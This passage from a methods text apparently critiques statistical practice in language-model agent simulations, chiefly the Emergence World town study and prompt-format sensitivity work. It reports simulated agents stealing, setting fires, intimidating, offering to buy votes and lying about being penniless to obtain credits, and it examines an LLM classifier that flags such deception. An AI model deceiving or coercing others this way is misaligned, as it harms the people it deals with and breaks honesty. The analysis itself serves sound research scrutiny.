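where *q*₁ is the chance that the reader labels a real collapse correctly and *q*₀ is the chance that the reader labels a real survival correctly. If the reader gets 10 percent of each wrong, both are 0.9 and the formula becomes 0.8 × true share + 0.1. Suppose the lake collapses in 60 percent of runs with model A and 40 percent with model B. The reported shares will average 58 and 42 percent, so the 20-point difference shrinks to 16.

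Detecting the smaller difference with 80 percent power takes about 149 runs per model instead of 94. The researcher can reverse the formula to recover the true shares, as in (0.58 − 0.1)/0.8 = 0.6, but this correction requires good estimates of the error rates and doesn't reduce the number of runs needed. In one example from Lee and colleagues, getting an interval less than 10 points wide takes about 200 cases that people have also labeled, more than the total number of runs in many of these experiments.

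Kappa gives a rough estimate of how much rater error shrinks the measured difference between models. If both classes are equally common and two raters make independent errors at the same rate *e*, kappa is (1 − 2*e*)², and the measured difference is the true difference multiplied by 1 − 2*e*, the square root of kappa. An error rate of 10 percent gives a kappa of 0.64. A kappa of 0.83 would correspond to an error rate of about 4.5 percent, which would reduce a 20-point difference to about 18 points.

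Errors that differ between models are more dangerous because they can create or reverse a difference in the results. Suppose the lake collapses in half of each model's runs, but the reader mistakes a fifth of model A's collapses for survivals because its agents stay so polite. The reported collapse rates will then be 40 percent for A and 50 percent for B.

*Bias and Uncertainty in LLM-as-a-Judge Estimation* (Fiedler, 2026) reports a reversal of this kind when two models graded other models' answers to biology questions. Gemma 3 was 4.8 percentage points more accurate than Qwen 2.5, but the two graders scored it 12.7 and 11.5 points lower. Both graded Qwen's answers much more accurately than Gemma's. Correcting the scores with the same error rates for Gemma and Qwen made the result worse, leaving Gemma 33 and 22 points behind. A method that used human-checked answers from each model separately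 put Gemma ahead again, but overstated its lead at about 14 points. A researcher who uses a reader to compare fisheries should therefore have people check a sample of runs from every model.

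## What can one reported run per model show? The Emergence World study

Emergence World is a simulated town where language-model agents trade, vote and sometimes burn down buildings over fifteen days. In 2026, Emergence AI, a New York startup, published results for five of these worlds. All ten agents survived in two worlds, and none survived in two others. The company ran each configuration several times but reported only one run of each, so it is hard to tell how much of this difference would recur in other runs.

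### The town and its economy

Akkil and colleagues gave the town more than 40 locations, New York's weather and access to live news. Each of the ten agents has a name, a role such as scientist or conflict mediator, and a stored memory of what has happened. The agents act by calling tools, some of which work only in one place. For example, an agent has to go to the police station to file a complaint.

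Each agent constantly loses energy and dies if its energy reaches zero. Recharging costs ComputeCredits, the town's currency. Each agent starts with three credits and can earn more by presenting its achievements to the others, who vote on which agents deserve a grant. It can also ask another agent for credits or steal up to ten at a time.

The prompt and the tool descriptions tell agents that theft, violence and arson are crimes. But the prompt also lists punching and intimidation among the ways to restore an agent's "influence", one of four needs the agent must maintain. The conflict mediator's role description also recommends "physical confrontations". An agent that punches a neighbor therefore breaks one instruction while following another.

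Any agent can propose a law. It passes once 70 percent of all agents support it, and the software then carries it out. A law can amend the constitution, create an agent or delete one.

Four worlds each ran on a single model: Claude Sonnet 4.6, Grok 4.1 Fast, Gemini 3 Flash or GPT-5-mini. In the fifth, Claude and GPT-5-mini each ran two agents, and Grok and Gemini each ran three. The team chose these versions partly for their low cost. All five worlds had the same roles, rules and starting credits, but the prompts differed slightly because each named the agent's model.

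### What happened in the five published runs

The crime counts below come from Akkil and colleagues' post announcing the study on the company's website. Tyl (2026), in *Five Worlds, Five Fates*, copied the voting figures from the company's charts.

| | Claude | Grok | Gemini | GPT-5-mini | Mixed |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Agents alive at the end | 10 | 0 | 10 | 0 | 3 |
| Crimes | 0 | 183 | 683 | 2 | 352 |
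| Proposals | 58 | 10 | 26 | 2 | 59 |
| Votes cast | 332 | 35 | 161 | 0 | 178 |
| Votes in favor | 98% | 80% | 73% | None cast | 63% |
| New articles in the constitution | 32 | 0 | 12 | 0 | 15 |
| Gini coefficient of credits | 0.48 | No survivors | 0.51 | No survivors | 0.59 |
| Credits given to others, per agent per day | 0.81 | No survivors | 1.40 | No survivors | 4.44 |

Grok's agents were fighting within hours and were all dead after about four days. GPT-5-mini's agents committed almost no crimes, but they neglected their own survival and died within a week.

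The 98 percent approval rate in Claude's world is weaker evidence of rubber-stamping than it seems, although Akkil and colleagues describe anything above 85 percent as a sign of it. The proposer's support counts automatically, so a proposal in a world of ten agents passes as soon as six others vote for it. Claude's agents cast an average of 5.7 votes per proposal, so most proposals probably passed on the sixth vote, before the remaining three agents could oppose them.

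The Gini coefficients are hard to compare because they cover only survivors, and the highest possible value depends on how many there are. Under the usual formula, it is 0.90 for ten agents and 0.67 for three. The mixed world had three survivors, so its 0.59 is close to the maximum and means that one of them held about nine tenths of the credits.

The published accounts also differ on voting in the mixed world. The paper reports that it had the highest participation of the five worlds and an approval rate close to 55 percent, the level below which the team refers to gridlock. In the company's charts, the mixed world had one more proposal than the next-highest world but only about half as many votes as Claude's world, and 63 percent of its votes were in favor.

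### What the unseen runs could establish

Akkil and colleagues write that they ran each configuration "several times", and that the numbers varied between runs but the "qualitative macro-behavior" was consistent. They present one representative run per world. They don't say how many runs they did or how they chose the representative ones, and they released logs only for those runs. They also say they make no statistical claims about model rankings.

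Consistent outcomes would be informative even with few runs. Suppose each configuration were run three times, and every run matched the published one on whether at least half the agents were alive at the end. Six of the fifteen runs would then end with at least half alive. If the choice of model made no difference, those six could fall among the fifteen runs in 5,005 equally likely ways. All three runs of every configuration would agree in only ten of these, a probability of 0.002. With five runs of each configuration, the probability would be about three in a million. So if the team's statement is right, the model very likely affects whether the agents survive.

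The same runs would show much less about any one model. If Claude's world stayed intact in three runs out of three, that would be compatible with a true rate as low as 29 percent, and five out of five would be compatible with 48 percent. The runs also wouldn't support a ranking by number of crimes. The team doesn't report how much the number of crimes usually varies between runs, so the gap between 683 crimes in Gemini's world and 352 in the mixed world may be large or small compared with that variation.

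Readers also have to trust the team's judgment of what counted as consistent. The team might have classed both a Gemini world with 200 crimes and one with 900 as violent, and a world with eight survivors as stable. A short table listing the survivors, crimes and votes in every run would have shown how much the runs varied.

In *Guardrails Between Agents*, Hyland-Wood, Robinson and Ewin (2026) rebuilt a smaller version of the town and ran a newer Grok model in it three times under identical rules. Across the three runs, between two and seven of the ten agents were alive after three days, and the number of crimes ranged from 0 to 33.

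### How the press ranked the models

The press mostly reported the five runs as a contest between models. In *Fortune*, Angelo's (2026) *Researchers let AI models run a simulated society. Claude was the safest* described each world's results without mentioning that there were other runs. Gizmodo's *Researchers Put AI Models in Charge of a Simulated Society* said that Grok had achieved "basically the worst of all worlds". It also misreported the 98 percent as the share of proposals that passed in Claude's world, when it is the share of votes in favor.

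An AI-generated entry in the OECD's incident database, *Grok AI Causes Total Societal Collapse in Simulation* (2026), went further. It credits both Claude and Gemini with having "maintained order", although Gemini's world had the most crimes of the five.

The company encouraged this reading. In their post, Akkil and colleagues credit Claude with "the strongest social stability", though they say further down that they make no causal claims about the models. ThePrint's *What happens in a world run by AI?* (2026) quotes Satya Nitta, the company's chief executive and an author of the paper, as saying that agents behaved very differently "based on their underlying model".

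Even within the published runs, the ranking depends on the measure. Gemini's world had nearly four times as many crimes as Grok's, but it also lasted nearly four times as long. If deaths are ignored, both had about 4.6 crimes per agent per day, though Grok's true rate was higher because its agents were dying during the run. Violations made up 5.3 percent of all actions in Gemini's world and 4.6 percent in Grok's. The mixed world had only three survivors but came first for places visited, variety of tools used and number of public posts.

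Some reported details don't match the published runs. ThePrint gives 204 crimes for Grok's world instead of 183. Tyl places Mira, an agent that voted for its own deletion, in Gemini's world, but all ten agents there survived. Mira may have died in the mixed world, where Gemini also played Mira, or in a run that the team didn't publish.

### Testing the labels against the rubric

Akkil and colleagues used a written rubric to give each world one of five labels. A world has collapsed if fewer than half of its starting agents are operational before the fifteen days end. "Dysfunction without governance" requires an intact population that commits few violations but doesn't vote. The label for complex mixed dynamics is for worlds that don't fit any of the other four cleanly.

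| World | Agents alive | The team's label | Label under the written rubric |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude | 10 | Stable deliberative governance | The same |
| Gemini | 10 | Shared hallucination with sustained conflict | The same, if the agents' stories were unfounded |
| Grok | 0 | Collapse | Collapse |
| GPT-5-mini | 0 | Dysfunction without governance | Collapse |
| Mixed | 3 | High-complexity mixed dynamics | Collapse |

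Two of the five labels contradict the rubric, which is supposed to classify how a world ends. GPT-5-mini's world had no survivors, so its population was not intact, and the mixed world fell below the threshold of five. By the rubric, three of the five worlds collapsed. The team's choices are understandable, because a single label hides the difference between GPT-5-mini's agents, which died of neglect, and Grok's, which died amid constant fighting.

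One of the paper's general conclusions is that outcomes cluster around a few distinct types. Five worlds with five different labels show no clustering. Under the written rubric there are three types, which looks more like clustering, but the cluster depends on grouping the GPT-5-mini and Grok worlds together.

The label for Gemini's world has a different weakness. One of its conditions is that cumulative violations keep rising through the whole period. A cumulative count can never fall, so any world with even a low, steady rate of violations would meet it. The other important condition is that agents share elaborate stories with no basis in the recorded state of the town, which a reader has to judge.

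The researchers did the reading themselves and have not yet reported how often independent raters agree with them. They plan to have a Gemini model apply the rubric and to compare its labels with their own, but even if the labels match, both could be wrong about GPT-5-mini's world.

### Why the mixed world has both 352 crimes and 237 violations

The company's post gives 352 crimes for the mixed world, but the violations in the paper's table of individual agents add up to 237: 55 fires, 24 thefts and 158 acts in a third column. According to the caption, the table covers punches, thefts and arson, so the third column should contain only punches.

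Threats are one possible explanation for the missing 115, but the table already includes at least one threat. The paper's definition of crime leaves out intimidation, while Akkil and colleagues include it in the crime indicator described on the project's GitHub page. In the table, the agent Kade has two thefts and one act in the third column, and the paper describes that act as intimidation.

The fire counts don't add up to the reported total either. The table lists 28 fires for the agent Flora, but the same account also gives 56. Using 56 would raise the table's sum to 265, still 87 short of the reported total. The post may also count failed attempts, which the paper excludes.

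The two documents may also describe different runs. According to the post, crime in the mixed world leveled off after April 8, when seven agents had died. According to the paper, Flora set twelve fires on Day 12, which would be April 9 if Day 1 was March 29, the first date in the paper's daily figures. None of these explanations is confirmed, but counting the tool calls in the released logs could settle the question.

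The deaths may also explain the leveling off, since only three of the ten agents were left to commit crimes. Akkil and colleagues suggest instead that violations had reached saturation or that the population had developed some restraint.

### Did Claude's agents pick up bad habits?

The study's best-known claim, that agents absorb the norms of those around them, also rests on the mixed world. Akkil and colleagues write in their post that Claude's agents, peaceful on their own, adopted "coercive tactics like intimidation and theft" in mixed company. But the paper records no violations by one of the two Claude agents, Lovely, and only three in 4,122 actions by the other, Kade. Those three were the threat and the two thefts, all directed at Flora after it had twice burned down Kade's home.

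In the all-Claude world, Kade committed no violations in 1,826 actions. If Kade's violation rate were the same in both worlds and each violation were independent, all three would fall in the longer record about a third of the time. The other nine agents in the all-Claude world also committed none, which strengthens the contrast. But the three acts came from one quarrel, so they are closer to one observation than three. They show that a Claude agent can retaliate when provoked. Researchers would need to see it steal from someone who had done it no harm to find out whether it picks up habits from its neighbors.

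Grok's agents changed in the opposite direction. Violations fell from 4.6 percent of their actions in their own world to 0.4 percent in the mixed one. The team attributes this to the influence of better-behaved neighbors. However, the 4.6 percent covers all ten roles, and Grok played only three in the mixed world. Gemini played the conflict mediator there, a role with instructions about physical confrontation. A fairer test would compare the same three roles in both worlds.

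Gemini's violations are similarly concentrated. Two Gemini agents, Flora and Mira, committed 216 of the 237 violations in the mixed world's one run, and the third Gemini agent committed three.

### Checking the deception classifier

Crimes can be identified from the particular tool each one requires, but lies require no particular tool. To find lies, Akkil and colleagues had Gemini 2.5 Flash read all 70,489 actions from the five worlds in batches of 50 and flag any deception. They then checked every flag against the records of credits, votes and actions, which is more than most studies of this kind do.

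| World | Flagged | Verified | Declared experiments | False alarms | Impossible to check |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude | 29 | 18 | 11 | 0 | 0 |
| Mixed | 28 | 12 | 0 | 7 | 9 |
| Gemini | 16 | 5 | 0 | 3 | 8 |
| Grok | 8 | 4 | 0 | 4 | 0 |
| GPT-5-mini | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 |

Fewer than half of the 81 flags were verified as deceptions. In several cases the classifier had flagged an agent for truthfully reporting a theft or a fire. The error rate also differed between worlds. The Claude and mixed worlds had almost the same number of raw flags, but 18 and 12 verified deceptions respectively.

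All 18 verified lies in Claude's world were false claims of poverty. An agent would tell one neighbor after another that it had no credits and was about to shut down, while the ledger showed that it had some. The team excluded 11 other flagged cases in which agents spread false claims as part of experiments they had announced. Claude's world had the most verified lies even though it had no crimes, which shows the risk of judging safety by one measure.

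This doesn't show that Claude's agents lied more than the others, because their world had ten living agents for the full fifteen days, while Grok's lasted about four. Claude's agents made about 0.12 verified false claims of poverty per agent per day, and Grok's made at least 0.10. A lie told to five neighbors also counts as five, and the team estimates that Claude's 29 flags came from about six episodes.

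The number of lies the classifier missed is unknown. The classifier received at most 300 characters of detail for each action, and when a request failed, the software counted the whole batch as honest. Checking a random sample of unflagged actions from each world would have given an estimate. The paper's breakdown by model also contains a small error. It attributes ten of the mixed world's twelve verified deceptions to Gemini agents but also reports that all three flags against Grok agents were verified, which makes thirteen.

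The team also looked for bribery and vote-buying. Grok's agents made about 25 offers to buy votes, but only two vote-buying deals and no bribes went through across all five worlds. A classifier that counted offers as completed deals would have made Grok's world look far more corrupt than it was.

### Tipping points and early warnings

In their post, Akkil and colleagues argue that agent societies "do not degrade gracefully" but reach tipping points where coordination suddenly locks in or fails. In the paper, they add that the worlds diverged within the first week and that the final outcomes were essentially fixed by then. The classifier's running totals allow a rough check of both claims. These totals are higher than the crime counts because they include every kind of violation, along with failed attempts and some mere mentions.

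| World | Day 1 | Day 3 | Day 7 | Day 10 | Day 11 | Last day |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude | 0 | 0 | 0 | 2 | 8 | 29 |
| Gemini | 14 | 90 | 249 | 504 | 547 | 1,018 |
| Grok | 51 | 244 | All dead | | | 414 |
| GPT-5-mini | 0 | 12 | 23 | No activity | | 23 |
| Mixed | 5 | 30 | 127 | 248 | 410 | 600 |

Only the mixed world shows a sudden jump, with 162 new flags on day 11, more than in its whole first week. Grok's world was violent from the start and added 51 to 100 flags on each of its first five days. Gemini's total climbed throughout the period without a collapse.

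The deaths may have been more abrupt, but the rules of the town could explain that. All agents start with the same few credits and lose energy constantly. If nobody earns more, they will run out at about the same time, even if their cooperation has been declining slowly for days. To find a real tipping point, researchers could vary one condition, such as the number of starting credits, in small steps and run each setting many times. A sharp drop in survival between two neighboring settings would be good evidence of a tipping point.

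Flags from the first week were no better at predicting outcomes. By day 7, Grok's agents were dead and GPT-5-mini's were dead or about to be, so there was little left to predict in those worlds. Among the other three, Gemini's world had about twice as many flags as the mixed world, but the mixed world was the one that lost seven agents. Claude's world had no flags until day 10, so a first-week check would have missed all 18 verified lies.

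With only five worlds, some early measure will almost always appear to predict survival. Two worlds kept their populations and three didn't. A measure unrelated to survival would still have a 20 percent chance of ranking the two intact worlds together at the top or bottom. The study uses eleven indicators, and if all of them were unrelated to survival and independent of each other, there would be a 91 percent chance that at least one perfectly separated the intact worlds from the rest.

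The team's statement about consistency raises another problem for early warnings. If every run of a configuration ends the same way, anyone who knows which model the agents use can predict the outcome without watching the first week. An early warning is therefore useful only when runs of the same configuration end differently. Testing such a warning would take many runs of one configuration, some that collapse and some that survive, with a prediction recorded for each at the end of the first week.

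## How much do results depend on prompt format and other design choices?

Like most experiments of this kind, Emergence World used one set of prompts for each configuration. Repeating a configuration shows how much its results vary by chance, but not how much they depend on the wording, which is the same in every run. A thousand runs of the fishery would give a very precise survival rate for one prompt, but the rate might be much higher or lower if the same rules were written as a bulleted list.

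*Hidden Measurement Error in LLM Pipelines Distorts Annotation, Evaluation, and Benchmarking* (Messing, 2026) shows that using only one model and one prompt wording can understate the uncertainty in a result. Three language models judged 4,676 pairs of chatbot answers from Chatbot Arena, a site where people vote for the better of two answers. Each model judged every pair under five wordings of the instructions. With samples of 2,000 pairs, 95 percent intervals based on one model and one wording contained the average over all fifteen combinations only 78 percent of the time. Smaller samples did better because their intervals were wider, while the extra data in larger samples only narrowed the interval around the result for one combination.

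### Changes of substance and changes of presentation

Some changes to an experiment alter the situation that the agents face, such as raising the payoffs, changing who can talk to whom, or letting agents remember four rounds instead of two. Other changes alter only the text that describes the situation, such as turning a paragraph into a table. Ye and colleagues call the first kind design-level changes and the second kind representation-level changes.

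Researchers learn something about shared resources if the lake's fish stock collapses more often when the fish grow more slowly, but if it collapses more often because the prompt uses bullet points, the result depends on an arbitrary formatting choice.

Some changes are hard to classify as format or substance. The warning that saved GPT-3.5's lake in the repeat of GovSim added little text to the prompt, but it changed the substance by telling the agents what would happen if everyone overfished.

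### One persona in three formats

Ye and colleagues tested how presentation affects results in a repeated Prisoner's Dilemma. In each of ten rounds, two agents choose at the same time whether to cooperate or defect. Each earns 3 points if both cooperate and 1 if both defect. If only one defects, it earns 5 and the other earns nothing. An agent therefore always earns more in a single round by defecting, but two agents that keep cooperating earn more than two that keep defecting.

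Both agents were copies of the same model and had the same persona, a strategic player who wants a high long-term payoff and looks for patterns to exploit. The researchers wrote this persona as prose, as bullet points and as a table, and ran each version 30 times with each of four models. GPT-5.2 agents cooperated in 98.2 percent of their decisions with the prose version and in 23.0 percent with the bullet-point version.

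The team's position paper reports a gap between prose and bullets of 76 percentage points for GPT-5.2, about 77 for Claude Haiku 4.5, 36 for Gemini 2.5 Flash and 1 for DeepSeek V3.2. The table below shows changes in the cooperation rate, in percentage points, using the more detailed figures from a follow-up by Ye, Cao and colleagues (2026), *The Butterfly Effect in LLM Social Simulations*. In the table, "ns" means the change was not statistically significant.

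| Change | GPT-5.2 | Claude | Gemini | DeepSeek |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Persona: prose to bullets | −75.2 | −77.7 | −35.7 | −1.3 |
| Persona: prose to table | −1.2 (ns) | −14.3 | −36.0 | −7.7 |
| Persona: bullets to table | +74.0 | +63.3 | −0.3 (ns) | −6.3 (ns) |
| Game: neutral to moral wording | +19.3 | +0.8 (ns) | −9.0 (ns) | +2.2 |
| Game: neutral to risk wording | +4.7 (ns) | +3.3 | −7.5 (ns) | −6.7 |
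| Memory: largest gap between formats | 6.2 | 2.7 (ns) | 13.8 (ns) | 1.0 (ns) |

The table format lowered DeepSeek's cooperation by 7.7 points, although the model's 1-point gap makes it look almost unaffected by formatting. Researchers who tested only one alternative format would have missed this effect.

A pilot that used only the prose persona would also have underestimated the number of runs needed, because GPT-5.2's agents cooperated almost all the time with that persona and their results hardly varied. The gap between prose and bullets has a 95 percent interval of 62.0 to 88.3 points, which implies a standard deviation of about 35 points for the differences between paired runs. Most of that variation must come from the runs with bullets.

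If the program could not read a reply after one retry, it counted the reply as a defection. A format that caused more unreadable replies would therefore look less cooperative. The team logged these failures, so anyone with the logs can count them for each format.

### Do the three personas mean the same thing?

The comparison between the prose and bulleted personas changes some wording along with the format. The prose persona begins "You are a strategic participant" and ends with an instruction to seek an advantage "while staying competitive". The bulleted version has the heading "Persona profile" and four short commands, the last of which is "Stay strategic and competitive". The content is similar, but competitiveness moves from a subordinate clause to a separate instruction.

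The bullets and the table match much more closely, since they contain the same four commands, word for word, and the table only adds labels such as "Goal" and "Style". Yet GPT-5.2's agents cooperated 74 points more with the table than with the bullets, and Claude's 63 points more. This comparison isolates the effect of format better than any other in the study, although the labels may have had some effect. "Style", for instance, could suggest that being competitive is a way of acting rather than a goal.

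Gemini showed the opposite pattern. Its cooperation was almost the same with bullets as with the table, but about 36 points higher with prose. The bullets and the table use the same wording, so Gemini may have been responding to the prose version's different wording rather than its layout. Testing a prose version that uses the same four commands would distinguish between these explanations.

### Moral wording, risk and memory

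In another test, Ye and colleagues kept the prose persona and the payoffs but described the game differently. The moral version asked agents to choose between cooperating fairly and exploiting the other person for personal gain. This wording raised GPT-5.2's cooperation by 19.3 points and had little or no clear effect on the other models.

The risk version described cooperation as "safer but vulnerable" and defection as riskier. But defecting always earns at least 1 point, while cooperating may earn nothing. The wording therefore misdescribes the payoffs to agents, which is more than a change of presentation.

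Even the neutral wording seems to have lowered GPT-5.2's cooperation. If moral wording added 19.3 percentage points, cooperation under the neutral wording was at most 80.7 percent, but the same prose persona cooperated 98.2 percent of the time in the persona test. The printed prompts for the two tests differ, though either could pass as a standard description of the game. In the persona test, agents read that their partner was another model with the same kind of prompt, and had to choose "a reasonable action". In the framing test, they read that their goal was to maximize their total points.

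The format of the agents' memory mattered less. The team showed agents the history of play as a table or in sentences, with or without summary statistics. For GPT-5.2, the largest gap between formats was 6.2 points. Gemini's was 13.8 points, but its runs varied too much for the gap to be statistically significant, so it is unclear whether memory format affects its results.

The team also simulated a social network of 100 agents with fixed opinions on AI regulation. Writing GPT-5.2's personas in prose instead of bullets made agents interact less with those who shared their views. The two papers report different results on which design choices matter in this network. In the position paper, showing GPT-5.2's agents ten posts instead of five significantly strengthened clustering by opinion, while making agents active more often had no significant effect. In the follow-up, also with 30 runs per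 condition, more frequent activity had a significant effect and the longer feed did not. The papers use different statistical tests, but the estimated effect of the longer feed also fell from 0.030 to 0.001 on the same scale, which suggests that the results of sensitivity tests may not repeat either.

### System prompts in the dictator game

Agents in commercial products usually also receive a system prompt, which contains standing instructions from the developer. In *Benevolent Dictators?*, Einwiller, Ghosh Dastidar and colleagues (2025) tested how this prompt affects behavior in the dictator game, where one player divides a sum of money and the other has no say. They call their method LLM-ABS ("LLM agent behavior study").

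They tested eight models with eight system prompts: an empty one, three very short ones such as "You are a helpful assistant", and four longer ones based on those of DeepSeek, Claude, Grok and Gemini. For each pairing of model and system prompt, they used ten neutral wordings of the task and repeated each ten times at a temperature of 1, which gave up to 100 decisions per pairing. In separate tests, they varied the amount of money and its unit.

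Most models usually split the money equally, whereas people give away about 28 percent on average, according to a 2011 review that the team cites. The short system prompts made little difference, except to Mixtral. DeepSeek's prompt made DeepSeek, Gemini, GPT and Llama more generous, and Grok's prompt did the same for Gemini, GPT and Llama. Claude's prompt had no marked effect on any model.

Raising the amount from 10 dollars to a much larger sum changes the substance of the task. People tend to give away a smaller share of larger sums, but Gemini's model gave away a larger share. It was also far more generous when the money was in "BTC" than in "Bitcoin", though both names refer to the same currency.

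Einwiller and colleagues base their description of these shifts on plots of the decisions, and their account is not entirely consistent. They list Llama among the models that became more generous, but also say it did not significantly change its splits across system prompts. Each model extracted the amounts from its own replies, so extraction errors may differ between models. The models are old and mostly small, including GPT-4.1 mini and Claude 3 Haiku, so the study's design is now more useful than its ranking of the models.

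The plots combine ten wordings with ten repeats of each, so a wide spread could come from the changes in wording or from variation between repeats. A researcher could separate the two by comparing the average result for each wording with the variation among repeats of the same wording.

### Sixty runs on one prompt or on six

Suppose a researcher can afford 60 runs of the fishery and wants to know how often agents cooperate under these rules, whatever reasonable prompt describes them. The result of each run is the overall average, plus an effect of its prompt, plus chance. With *P* prompts and *R* runs of each, the variance of the estimated average is

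σ²(prompt)/*P* + σ²(run)/(*PR*).

This is a short version of Messing's formula, which also has terms for judges, test questions and temperatures. All runs of one prompt share that prompt's effect, so adding runs reduces only the second term.

Suppose results from repeated runs of the same prompt have a standard deviation of 20 points, and the true averages of different prompts have a standard deviation of 10 points.

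| Design | Variance from prompts | Variance from runs | Standard error, in points |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 prompt, 60 runs | 100 | 6.7 | 10.3 |
| 1 prompt, 600 runs | 100 | 0.7 | 10.0 |
| 6 prompts, 10 runs each | 16.7 | 6.7 | 4.8 |
| 60 prompts, 1 run each | 1.7 | 6.7 | 2.9 |

Spreading the same number of runs over six prompts halves the standard error, while running one prompt ten times as often hardly reduces it. A researcher who uses only one prompt also can't see how much results vary between prompts. Sixty runs with a standard deviation of 20 points give an estimated standard error of 2.6 points, about a quarter of the true figure.

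With 60 runs, using a different prompt for each would give the most precise average, but writing 60 equivalent prompts is difficult. Separating the effect of the prompt from chance also requires running at least some prompts more than once. Suppose six prompts, run ten times each, have average cooperation rates of 45, 54, 61, 64, 70 and 78 percent. The variance of these averages is about 136. If the standard deviation between runs of the same prompt is 20 points, chance accounts for 20²/10 = 40 of that variance. This leaves about 96 for differences between prompts, or a standard deviation of about 10 points.

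The overall average is 62 percent. The 95 percent interval should be calculated from the six prompt averages, which gives 50 to 74 percent. Treating the 60 runs as independent would give 56 to 68 percent, which is too narrow for a claim about prompts in general.

Testing a single prompt is better when the claim concerns only that prompt. A company that has already settled on its agent's instructions would learn more from running them 60 times, with a standard error of 2.6 points, than from running them ten times, with a standard error of 6.3 points.

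Researchers gain more from extra prompts when results vary more between prompts. In the Prisoner's Dilemma, the averages for the three persona formats have a standard deviation of about 43 points for GPT-5.2 and 4 for DeepSeek. On MMLU, a multiple-choice test of general knowledge, Messing found that models' accuracy ranged only from 83.9 to 85.3 percent across four wordings, and that prompts contributed 2.7 percent of the variance of the average score. A small pilot with several prompts can show how much results vary between prompts in a given experiment.

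Kishore (2026), in *How many prompts, models, and runs?*, makes a similar calculation with simulated data in which language models rate requests written by English learners. The reliability score, from 0 to 1, measures how well a rating would generalize to other acceptable prompts and models. A single rating scored 0.74. Five runs of the same prompt raised the score to 0.78, while four prompts with one run each raised it to 0.84. Kishore chose how much the simulated ratings varied and made the differences between runs small, so repeating runs may improve reliability more in an economic experiment than these figures suggest.

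The prompts must differ enough to reveal sensitivity to wording but still describe the same experiment. Kishore recommends using six to ten wordings that vary features such as the order of the instructions, and having two experts confirm beforehand that they are equivalent. Lowering the temperature doesn't replace testing several wordings, because it makes runs of one prompt more alike without changing the differences between prompts.

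One unsuitable prompt can greatly increase the measured effect of prompt wording. Messing excluded a fifth wording of the MMLU prompt, which didn't ask for the answer as a letter, because many replies to it were cut off before giving an answer. Counting those replies as wrong would have raised the prompts' share of the variance from 2.7 to 70 percent.

An average over prompts can also hide large differences between them. GPT-5.2 cooperated at rates of 98, 23 and 97 percent under three prompt formats, and the average of 73 percent is far from all three. Researchers should therefore publish the result for each prompt, which also makes it harder to report only the most favorable one.

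### Auditing a claim

Ye and colleagues argue that a claim based on a simulation should be no stronger than the tests of its robustness. They organize these tests with a checklist called TRAILS. Changes of substance fall into three levels:

- **Agent:** the model, its persona, its reasoning and its memory.
- **Interaction:** who acts when, what they can see and do, and how any intervention works.
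- **System:** the network, the institutions, and the size and makeup of the population.

A separate part of the checklist covers presentation, including formatting, wording, the order of instructions and how the prompt shows past events. Studies that recommend a policy need the most checks, while those that explore a possibility need only modest ones.

To apply the checklist, a researcher fills in a Social Simulation Audit Card with the claim, the changes to test, and how much the result may shift before the claim fails. The researcher also decides whether each change is relevant to the social process under study. After the runs, the claim receives one of four verdicts.

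| Verdict | When it applies |
|---|---|
| Robust | The claim holds under all the changes tested, and the tests are broad and precise enough |
| Scope-limited | The claim holds only under some of the relevant conditions |
| Implementation-sensitive | An irrelevant choice, such as persona format, substantially changes the conclusion |
| Inconclusive | The tests are too few or too imprecise to decide |

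Whether GPT-5.2's agents cooperated stably in the Prisoner's Dilemma depended on how the experiment was implemented. The evidence that the social network produced an echo chamber was inconclusive, because the team had not specified how much clustering would count as one.

The verdict depends heavily on which changes the researcher considers relevant. Ye and colleagues treat the probability that an agent is active in a given round as irrelevant to echo chambers, but how often people post could well be part of how echo chambers form. If so, an effect of this probability on the results would limit the scope of the claim rather than count against it. Researchers must explain each of these decisions on the card, so readers can at least see which ones they disagree with.

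Every empirical method is sensitive to the researcher's choices. Surveys depend on the wording of their questions, and older simulations depend on their starting conditions. Ye and colleagues agree, but reply that other fields have developed routine checks for this reason, such as repeating an analysis under many reasonable specifications. The comparison with other methods would be a stronger objection if the effects were small. A survey would not be usable without such checks if its answers moved by 74 points when its instructions changed from a list to a table.

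Another objection is that these audits are expensive. The team replies that researchers can match the audit to the strength of the claim, start with the choices most likely to affect it, and state what they left untested. Their own Prisoner's Dilemma tests need fairly few games. Separately testing three persona formats, three descriptions of the game and four memory formats, with 30 runs of each, takes 300 two-agent games per model. Testing every combination would take 1,080. The smaller design can't show how the choices interact, such as whether moral wording would restore cooperation among agents with the bulleted persona.

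Testing each format on a single agent with a scripted partner would also save money, but the results may not carry over to a group. Ye and colleagues tested GPT-5.2 with four scripted partners and with a copy of itself. Switching from prose to bullets changed cooperation by an average of 27 points with the scripted partners and by 75 points with the copy. Switching from prose to a table changed it by 59 points with the scripted partners but by only 1 point with the copy.

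With a partner that always cooperated, agents whose persona was written as a table earned 2 points more per round than those whose persona was written in prose. That is the largest difference the payoffs allow, so the table agents must have defected in nearly every round and the prose agents in almost none. Yet two table agents playing each other cooperated about 97 percent of the time. A researcher who tested agents only with the always-cooperating partner would have concluded that tables reduce cooperation most, but when agents played each other, bullet points reduced it most.

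## How can behaviour be compared across model families?

Models from different families may also differ in size, age and how long they reason before answering. If the lake survives more often with Claude agents than with GPT agents, any of these differences could be the cause, so a researcher has to rule them out before attributing the result to the model family.

### What to match and what to report

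*Shachi* (Kuroki, Tian and colleagues, 2025) divides an agent into four parts: the language model, a configuration that sets its identity and instructions, a memory, and tools. To compare models fairly, researchers change the model and keep the other three parts the same. Changing the model also introduces other differences, some of which researchers can match and others they can only report.

| Difference | What to match | What to report |
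|---|---|---|
| Version | Release dates, where possible | Full identifier and dates of the runs |
| Size | Price or the developer's own tier, since many sizes are secret | Price at the time of the runs |
| Reasoning effort | On for every model or off for every model | The setting and the reasoning tokens used |
| Sampling | Temperature and other settings | Values requested, and any the service ignored |
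| Context length | The history each agent sees | Any history the program cut |
| Tools | The same tools and descriptions | How often each model used them |
| Failed outputs | The same rule for retries | Number of failures for each model |

Reasoning effort can affect behaviour as much as the choice of model. In the asset markets of Saxena and colleagues, six agents running Qwen3-14B produced a price bubble in all 20 runs with reasoning on and in none of the 40 runs with it off. Comparing a reasoning Qwen with a non-reasoning GPT would therefore reveal little about how the two families differ.

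The best way to match context length across models is to give every agent the same text. Models split text into tokens differently, so a limit of 10,000 tokens may remove an early round from one model's history but not from another's.

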